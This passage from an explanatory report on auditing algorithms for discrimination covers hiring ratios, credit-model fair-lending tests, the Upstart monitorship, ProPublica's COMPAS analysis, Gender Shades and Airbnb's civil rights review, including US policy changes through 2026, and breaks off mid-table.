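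The best argument for the ratio is that it is much easier to check than validation. Two auditors with the same hiring records will calculate the same number, without seeing any code or agreeing on what makes a good employee. A legislature can therefore require it from every employer, as New York City did in its bias audit law. For one common type of validation study, the Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 pieces of documentation that the Guidelines treat as essential.

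This is a good defence of the ratio as a first check, which the EEOC described in 2023 as a way to draw an initial inference and prompt an employer to find out more. It is a weaker defence of the ratio as a pass mark, because a low ratio leads to further questions about the job and the alternatives, but a high one usually ends the inquiry, even if the tool is useless.

### The federal position to December 2026

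In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC confirmed that Title VII covers hiring algorithms and called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". It advised employers to ask vendors whether their assessments relied on the rule or on a test of statistical significance. An employer could still be liable if the vendor's assessment was wrong. The guidance had no legal force of its own, and the agency removed it from its website in January 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office.

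In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to "eliminate" disparate impact liability from civil rights enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026). The Justice Department quotes his complaint that the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The EEOC then told its staff to close most pending investigations based on disparate impact alone and to issue letters that let the complainants sue, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. One complainant sued the EEOC for dropping the investigation.

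The Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, when it concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters outperformed others, and the Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful discrimination. The Office would presume that hiring tests are job-related and require employers to show only that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose.

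This argument casts legal doubt on designing software to pass the four-fifths rule. A vendor that retrains a model because too few Black applicants passed is changing it for a racial reason. In the Office's view, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By contrast, the EEOC had said in 2023 that an employer that discovered an adverse impact while developing a tool could generally adjust the tool to reduce it.

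The National Law Review notes that the opinion, which is not a court ruling or a statute, binds only the EEOC. But agencies have begun to withdraw the Guidelines. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its civil service rules in July 2026, and the Labor Department's rescission of its version for federal contractors took effect in October. On October 16 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to rescind the parts on adverse impact and validation, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The agency planned to issue the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. No report of its publication had appeared by early December, so the Guidelines apparently still applied to private employers.

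Title VII would remain in force after rescission, so applicants could still sue. Employers would still have to justify a disparate impact, but they would no longer have the federal instructions that many have used to do so. State law may also matter more. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and New Jersey has adopted disparate impact rules that address automated hiring tools.

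Auditors may also lose some of their data. To calculate an adverse impact ratio, they need to know applicants' race or sex, and the Guidelines require employers to keep the records needed for this. A separate EEOC proposal, still at an earlier stage, would end that requirement. In November 2026, the EEOC also sent the White House a rule to abolish the annual report in which large employers count their workers by race and sex, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). The National Law Review warns that these changes together could remove the main federal requirement to collect demographic data on job applicants.

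## Disparate impact testing of credit models

American lenders were testing statistical models for discrimination long before people talked about AI audits. Federal law prohibited lenders from discriminating, regulators could inspect them, and they had to keep records of applications and decisions. The testers worked for the lender or its regulator, so they had direct access to the model and its data. Most later AI audits have lacked at least one of these advantages.

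Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it to race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the rules in 2011, traces their history in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). In 1977 the Federal Reserve added a footnote to the rules that applied the "effects test" from *Griggs*, another name for disparate impact, to credit decisions. It later warned in its official commentary that plaintiffs could challenge even neutral factors in a credit scoring system.

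Regulation B also requires lenders to keep most consumer applications, and the information used to judge them, for 25 months, so bank examiners can review past decisions. Since 1991, regulators have had to refer a case to the Justice Department when they believe a lender has engaged in a pattern of illegal denials.

### Validating a bank's models

Bank regulators developed a separate check on whether models work. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have each model validated by people with some independence from its developers. The guidance covered every bank the two agencies supervised, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026), and a third regulator adopted it in 2017.

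In April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept the principle of "effective challenge", meaning that objective experts criticise a model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation still has three parts, which for a credit model are examining its design and data, comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, and monitoring it as customers and the economy change.

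But the new guidance is weaker. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They left out generative AI and AI agents. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that in August 2026 the OCC and another bank regulator, the FDIC, also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks.

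Validation does not test for discrimination, because the regulators define model risk by its financial consequences for the bank. A model that predicts repayment well can pass validation while rejecting far more Black applicants than white ones. Detecting that disparity requires a fair lending test.

### Choosing an outcome and estimating race

The tester first chooses an outcome, such as approval or the interest rate. This choice affects the result because a lender may approve two groups equally often but charge one of them more. Approval rates can also mislead if the lender's advertising reaches only the strongest candidates in one group, because people who never applied do not appear in the data.

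The tester needs to know applicants' race. Mortgage lenders collect and report it, which let reporters at The Markup study mortgage denials. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking, so testers estimate race from the applicant's name and address.

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the census who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts those odds according to where people of each race live. With only two groups, the formula is:

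P(Black | surname, place) = P(Black | surname) × P(place | Black) / [P(Black | surname) × P(place | Black) + P(white | surname) × P(place | white)]

Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood that holds 0.04% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

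(0.5 × 0.0004) / (0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.8

The estimate can be 0.8 even when the neighbourhood is not mostly Black. In a country with 40 million Black and 200 million white residents, the neighbourhood would have 16,000 Black residents and 20,000 white ones. The estimate is higher than the Black share of residents because a surname shared by equal numbers of Black and white people is five times as common among Black people, whose population is one-fifth the size.

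The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption is wrong if, for example, a large white family with this surname has settled in the neighbourhood. People also change their surnames when they marry. The census describes residents, who may differ from applicants. If white residents of this neighbourhood were twice as likely as Black residents to apply for a loan, the probability that an applicant is Black would be 0.67 instead of 0.8.

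Even accurate probabilities can produce the wrong disparity. Suppose that 100 applicants each have a 0.8 probability of being Black, and another 100 each have a probability of 0.2. The lender approves 54 of the first hundred and 66 of the second. A tester who assigns everyone to their likelier race will report a gap of 12 percentage points, but the same numbers fit very different realities:

- The lender may approve 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants in both sets. The true gap is then 20 points.
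- The lender may ignore race but approve fewer people from poorer neighbourhoods, so that everyone in the same set has the same chance. The true gap is then about 7 points.

In the first case the true adverse impact ratio is 0.71, but the tester would calculate 0.82 and conclude that the lender satisfied the four-fifths rule. Some testers count each applicant in the first set as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one instead of assigning each person to one race. This method gives a gap of about 7 points in both cases, which is correct in the second case but even less accurate than assigning one race in the first.

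### From a disparity to a better model

For approvals, the tester can calculate the adverse impact ratio. Interest rates require a different measure, commonly the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of all the rates. If Black borrowers pay 22% on average, white borrowers pay 21%, and the standard deviation is 5 points, the result is 0.2. The tester also has to decide how large a difference matters in practice.

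Under the effects test, as in employment cases, a lender could justify a disparity with a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay, unless a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need about as well.

To find one, developers measure the accuracy and disparity of the existing model on applicants who were not in its training data. They then build many variants, by dropping variables, as hiring vendors do, or by changing the settings of the training algorithm. They can also make the algorithm minimise a combined score:

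score = prediction error + λ × disparity

With λ at zero, the algorithm optimizes only for accuracy. As the developer raises λ, the algorithm puts more weight on reducing the disparity, even if prediction error increases. The developer uses the race estimates to train or compare the variants, but the finished model does not take race as an input, because that would be disparate treatment. Some variants are worse than others on both accuracy and disparity, and the developer can discard them. Choosing among the rest means deciding how much accuracy, if any, a lender should have to give up.

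### The Upstart monitorship

The parties disagreed over that decision in the best-documented outside test of an AI lending model. Upstart runs a platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, drawing on data that include applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings.

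Upstart already had a no-action letter from the CFPB, which offered reassurance that the regulator would not take action over the model. In return, according to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*, Upstart compared the model's results with those of a hypothetical traditional model that used no machine learning. The CFPB also required the company to notify it of significant changes to the model and to regularly test the model's adverse impact and its accuracy for each group.

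In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor would choose the tests after consulting all three parties and reviewing Upstart's data. Upstart signed the contract with the firm, so under the strict rule this was a second-party audit, but two of Upstart's critics had helped to commission it.

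The monitor's team included statistical specialists and had access to the model and its underlying data. It published four reports, ending with Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). The team first looked for close proxies, meaning variables that improve a model's predictions mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic, and did not find sufficient evidence of any. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the main reason they helped to predict repayment. The team tested variables only individually, so it could have missed a proxy that the model created by combining several.

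The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, and that the difference was both statistically and practically significant. Upstart called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor also found pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but all were too small to meet its threshold for practical significance. The parties nevertheless wrote in their joint announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), that the monitor had found no pricing disparities.

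The monitor, Relman Colfax, assumed that the model served a legitimate business need and looked for alternatives. It found one that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparities for Black applicants. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended applying the same methods to later versions instead of adopting that alternative. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including criteria for searching for alternatives.

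Relman Colfax and Upstart disagreed over how accurate an alternative model had to be. Any measurement of accuracy is uncertain because it depends on which borrowers happen to be in the test data. Suppose the existing model scores 80.0 on some measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of one point either way, and an alternative with a much smaller racial disparity scores 79.7. Relman Colfax would treat the alternative as good enough because it is likely to perform within the existing model's range. Upstart argued that this approach would unacceptably compromise accuracy.

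Upstart's concern was reasonable, because 79.7 is the best estimate of the alternative's accuracy, and a lender that accepted a small loss at every update might end up with a much worse model. But requiring the alternative to score at least 80.0 would make the search almost pointless. If developers chose the existing model because it scored highest among many candidates, part of its lead is probably luck, and hardly any alternative will match it. Relman Colfax warned that under such a rule lenders might rarely, if ever, adopt less discriminatory models. The firm rejected Upstart's technical arguments but conceded that a court might agree with Upstart on the law. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the question unresolved.

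### The end of the federal effects test

The CFPB has since removed the legal basis for that question from Regulation B. It cited the executive order against disparate impact liability when it proposed the change in November 2025. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. Regulation B now includes a statement that the effects test does not apply under ECOA.

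The CFPB based its case on the wording of ECOA. The main employment discrimination law forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" workers because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court has read both phrases as referring to effects. ECOA has no similar phrase and forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Federal Reserve had relied instead on congressional reports, including one in which a Senate committee told courts they could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

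Opponents replied that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans also lacks such a phrase, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. This is probably their best argument, because the section's wording is close to ECOA's. The CFPB answered that the section exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

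Opponents said that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. But the CFPB said that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and discourage models that would expand access to credit.

Proxies remain illegal under the new rule if a lender designs or applies them intending to favour or harm a protected group. Relman Colfax, the Upstart monitor, used a broader test, under which an education variable would generally have been unlawful if it predicted repayment mainly because it revealed race, whether or not anyone intended that.

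The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Two fair housing and community groups and two companies that test credit models had already sued in Washington. Both companies have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test, and one of them, BLDS, had worked on the Upstart monitorship. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, and both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule was still in effect in November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026), and given the court timetable, it probably still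 was in December.

Lenders still have reasons to test their models. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans, and some states' discrimination laws cover it in other lending too. In those states, a lender may still have to justify a model that disadvantages a protected group, and state officials or borrowers may be able to sue. One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks would therefore keep their compliance programmes largely unchanged. Other commenters asked the agency to confirm that lenders could go on estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on other laws.

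## Investigative journalism and public audits of named systems

Journalists who audit an algorithm can choose their target and publish what they find, but they usually can't inspect the model or demand records as a regulator can. They start with public information, such as prices on a website or files that a government office must release on request. They then link the system's outputs to other data, such as where customers live or who is later arrested, and calculate whether one group fares worse. Before publication they ask the company to respond, and the more careful newsrooms also publish their data and method.

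In December 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the office-supplies chain Staples showed online customers different prices for the same products. Its reporters simulated visits to the chain's website from over 42,000 US ZIP codes and checked the price of the same stapler from each, according to WORLD's *Only deal in town*. Prices for several products differed by about 8% on average depending on location.

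The *Wall Street Journal* found that Staples seemed to charge less online where customers had a competitor nearby. Distance to a rival's shop explained about 90% of the pattern, Nicholas Diakopoulos writes in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), a guide to this kind of reporting published by Columbia Journalism Review. The companies the *Journal* investigated replied that they were doing what physical shops do and that costs vary from place to place, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*. The *Journal* also found that areas with discounts tended to have higher incomes. Staples may never have considered income, but its pricing still put poorer areas at a disadvantage.

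The *Journal* could choose the inputs, because anyone can request a web page. Reporters who only see outputs have to guess what produced them, and Diakopoulos describes a wrong guess by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. During the 2012 presidential election, ProPublica collected thousands of emails that the Obama campaign had sent to supporters, and surveyed the recipients about themselves. It reported that in one case the campaign was targeting people by age. After the election, its journalists learned that the campaign had used donation history, which was correlated with age.

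A reporter who controls the inputs can still measure the wrong output. Michael Keller of *The Daily Beast* wanted to know which words, such as "abortion", an iPhone would not correct when a user misspelt them. He first queried the phone's software directly, but when he typed the words on an actual phone, it corrected some that the software had left alone. He therefore ran simulated iPhones and had a script type each word as a person would.

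### COMPAS in Broward County

In May 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, the best-known audit of this kind. It covered COMPAS, a commercial program developed by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. According to the article, Northpointe derived the scores from 137 questions that defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. Shortly before publication, Northpointe told the reporters some of the factors in the formula, such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

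The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes each step of their work. The sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 randomly chosen cases, they found errors in just under 4%.

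The reporters counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, but did not count traffic tickets or missed court dates. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters combined its medium and high categories into one "higher risk" group. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
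|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrests among people with higher scores | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

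The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was much higher for white defendants.

Black defendants in the data also had longer criminal records, so the reporters fitted a model that held constant the number of earlier offences, age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. They concluded that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no earlier offences and no later arrest. His estimated chance of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

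This second result is weaker evidence than the table because the model sorted people into three broad age groups. Youth was the strongest predictor of a high score, so if Black defendants were younger than white ones within each group, age would account for part of the gap. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from public data. It disputes some of ProPublica's claims about what COMPAS computes and suggests that the scores may often be wrong.

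Leaving race aside, COMPAS was not very accurate. Given two defendants, it ranked their risk correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the people it rated higher risk for violent crime, only 20% were arrested for such a crime within two years.

### How both sides could be right

Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, published a 37-page critique, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. The company's main argument was based on the last row of the table. Among people whom COMPAS rated higher risk, similar shares of each race reoffended, so the label meant much the same for a Black defendant as for a white one. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV) and call equality between groups predictive parity.

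Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that the disparity grew when only high scores were counted, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. It also cited Northpointe's user guide, under which medium scores attract supervisors' attention too.

In another reply, ProPublica wrongly claimed that among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. Its own table gives 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The reporters had relied on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score raises the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but white defendants started from lower odds, so their probability of a new arrest was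 still lower.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why the two sides' figures had to conflict. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 400 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, the tool misses 35% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. The tool then wrongly flags about 43% of the people who don't reoffend in the first group, and about 29% in the second.

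In the first group, the tool correctly flags 325 people. Since they are 60% of everyone it flags, it also wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 non-reoffenders, or 43%. In the second group, it correctly flags 260 people and wrongly flags about 173 of the 600 non-reoffenders, or 29%. The tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure, yet its false positive rates differ by 14 percentage points.

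Chouldechova's general formula, where p is the share of the group that reoffends (the base rate), FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the two groups above, this gives:

0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.43

0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29

If a tool has the same positive predictive value for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false positive rate, its false negative rate, or both must differ between the groups. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any imperfect tool with predictive parity would have made unequal errors there. Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance by writing better code while keeping a high-risk label equally predictive for both groups.

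Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Their three conditions were that a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in each group, that the average score among people who reoffend is equal across groups, and that the average score among people who do not reoffend is also equal across groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

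### Choosing a criterion

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a recent restatement of the dispute, concludes that both sides were right. This is true of their arithmetic, but neither set of numbers settles whether COMPAS was fair. The unequal error rates follow from predictive parity and unequal base rates, so they do not prove that Northpointe built a faulty tool. The tool can still harm people it wrongly labels, despite its predictive parity.

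Northpointe's criterion matters to a judge who has to act on a score. If the error rates in the example were 29% and 35% for both groups, 69% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same label differently depending on their group.

ProPublica's criterion matters more to a defendant who will not reoffend. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives a harsher penalty to everyone labelled high-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label added 30 days in jail, Black defendants in Broward who did not reoffend would serve on average 30 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 6.6, more days than white defendants who did not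 reoffend. If the label instead brought help with finding work, the same error rates would give the Black defendants more help. An auditor therefore needs to know what happens to people who are flagged before choosing the criterion.

Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap in error rates. In the first version of her paper, from 2016, Chouldechova looked at people charged with misdemeanours and found that Black defendants had higher false positive rates even among those with few earlier offences. She concluded that some uses of risk scores call for balanced error rates, even if that means giving up some predictive parity. An auditor who agrees must still decide whether to balance errors overall or among people with similar records.

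*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that the COMPAS data contain racial bias and that models such as COMPAS amplify it. It argues that correcting for this bias does not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. This weakens the claim that a fairer tool must be a much worse one, though it does not refute Chouldechova's formula.

Both sides also used arrests to measure crime, because nobody has a record of every crime. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong, and so are the error rates and predictive values that each side calculated.

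Because ProPublica published its data, other people could check and reuse its work. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) examined how COMPAS scored Hispanic defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an error that earlier users of the data had missed. ProPublica had meant to keep only people it could follow for two years. It dropped people assessed after 1 April 2014 if they had no new arrest, but mistakenly kept 998 who had one. This raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

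The mistake also inflated the predictive values, which both sides had used. ProPublica's central comparison still held, partly because it used error rates. The false positive rates did not change, because ProPublica calculated them only from people who had not reoffended, and the false negative rates barely changed.

### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

Errors were easier to define in audits of face analysis software. Among other things, these programs label the person in a photograph as a man or a woman, and an auditor can compare each label with a known answer. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They didn't need to request records, because the companies sold access to anyone.

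Existing test collections consisted mostly of photographs of lighter-skinned people, so a program could score well overall while failing on everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. They then calculated error rates for the four combinations of gender and lighter or darker skin.

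Microsoft's program misclassified 6.3% of all the faces, but its error rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. None of the three programs misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing only by gender or only by skin type would have understated the error rates for darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini sent the companies their results before publication. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), she and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the *Gender Shades* test to see what had changed, and added Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions of their systems within seven months of the first audit.

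| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The pattern suggests that public naming prompted the companies to fix their products, since reductions this large, this soon after the audit, are unlikely to be a coincidence. But this was not a controlled experiment. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not rule out that these companies had also been improving from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so some of their progress may not carry over to other photographs or tasks.

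Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and that guessing gender is a different task from identifying a person. The second point is correct, and it limits what either audit can show about police searches for suspects. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. The protests make it impossible to say how much the audits contributed to that decision.

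### Mortgages and the missing credit scores

In 2021, Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of The Markup, another non-profit newsroom, analysed more than two million applications for conventional home loans in the federal mortgage records for 2019. Kirchner had also worked on the COMPAS investigation. To compare similar applicants, the reporters held 17 factors constant, including income, debts and loan size. They found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants, and 40% more likely to reject Latino applicants, than similar white applicants.

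Banking and mortgage industry groups raised the serious objection that the analysis left out credit scores. Suppose a lender rejects 10% of applicants with good credit scores and 30% of those with poor ones, regardless of race. If 80% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants have good scores, the lender will reject 14% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. A reporter without the scores would find Black applicants 43% more likely to be rejected, even though the lender treated applicants with the same score identically.

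The Markup could not account for credit scores, because lenders report them to the government but regulators remove them from the public files to protect borrowers' privacy. Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used the confidential files in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), and concluded that credit scores and other measures of risk explained most of the racial gap in rejections. A gap of one or two percentage points remained, and they attributed at least part of it to risks their data did not record.

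Their study is much better evidence on whether lenders treated equally risky applicants differently. The wider disparity still matters, because under the effects test a lender might have had to justify relying on credit scores. The Markup's data could show that the disparity existed, but not how much of it came from unequal treatment.

### Inside access in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, got more access to a system than any of these reporters. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud and investigated some of those ranked highest. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, and published its findings with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023.

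Because the reporters had the model itself, they could run the housing auditors' matched-pair test without sending anyone to an office. They invented a welfare recipient, changed one characteristic and recalculated the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise it. The model used 315 characteristics, including caseworkers' subjective judgements, for example of a person's appearance. The reporters could have learned from investigation records alone who came under suspicion, but not which characteristics had raised their scores.

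The training data was another weakness. The city had trained the model on about 12,000 past investigations, so the data covered only people whom officials had already decided to investigate. If officials had looked harder at some groups than at others, the model could rate those groups as more likely to commit fraud even if they weren't.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with a model called Smart Check, which flagged welfare applications for further investigation. It used only 15 characteristics and left out gender and nationality. The city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, many of whom opposed the project. It also gave Lighthouse Reports and its partners, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, unusual access to the system and to the results of its own tests. They published the story in June 2025.

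The city had decided that the burden of wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups, but its first model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data until the gap had largely closed. When they tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than other applicants, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project that November.

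## Civil rights audits of technology companies

Companies commission civil rights audits of themselves, typically when they are under public criticism. The auditor, usually a civil rights lawyer or advocate, interviews executives, staff and campaigners, reads the company's policies and asks how employees apply them. The auditor then writes a report with recommendations, which the company may publish along with its promises.

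A statistical test has a narrower scope than a civil rights audit. If Black guests have trouble booking rooms on a rental website, a paired test can estimate how often hosts refuse them and accept similar white guests. The test cannot show whether the staff who answer complaints have clear instructions for dealing with racism, but an auditor can find out by asking them. Interviews do not produce a refusal rate, however, so nobody can tell whether the auditor's recommendations worked without separate measurements.

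### Airbnb's review and the question of photographs

Airbnb hosts, who rent out homes for short stays, could originally see a guest's name and photograph before accepting a request. In 2015 the Harvard researchers Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky ran a correspondence study, sending about 6,400 hosts in five American cities requests that differed only in the guest's name. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with white-sounding names and 42% from guests with Black-sounding names. Black travellers also described refusals under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack. Their accounts contributed to the months of criticism described in Fortune's *Airbnb Is Revamping Its Rules to Help Fight Racial Discrimination* (2016).

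Airbnb hired Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union executive, to lead a 90-day review. She convened senior staff from 18 departments and consulted civil rights groups, regulators and people who had experienced discrimination. In *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion*, Murphy (2016) reported that the company's own research generally confirmed that minorities struggled more than others to book, but she gave no rates. She also found that customer service staff lacked clear procedures for complaints, and suggested that Airbnb may have been slow to act because its workforce was not diverse enough.

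Airbnb agreed to make every user accept a non-discrimination commitment and to set up a permanent team of engineers and researchers to work on bias. It also promised to expand Instant Book, which lets guests who meet a host's preset conditions book without individual approval. Some hosts had apparently told a guest that a home was unavailable, then offered it for the same dates to someone of another race, the kind of lie at issue in *Havens Realty*. Airbnb promised that its software would block the dates whenever a host turned a guest away by saying the home was unavailable.

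Some advocates wanted Airbnb to remove guests' photographs, but Murphy argued that guests should not have to hide who they were. In 2018 Airbnb nevertheless began withholding a guest's photograph until the host had accepted the booking request. Airbnb later estimated that this closed about a fifth of the gap in booking success between Black and white guests, or less than half a percentage point, an effect that interviews could not have established.

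### Project Lighthouse

Airbnb could make that estimate because of Project Lighthouse, a measurement system it launched in 2020 after negotiations with the racial justice group Color Of Change. The system uses guests' photographs and first names to estimate what race a host would perceive, whereas lenders' testers estimate race from surnames and addresses.

Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain how the system tries to keep anyone from learning a particular guest's perceived race. They use a tiny example with five guests:

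| Guest | Requests accepted | Requests rejected | Rejections after anonymisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
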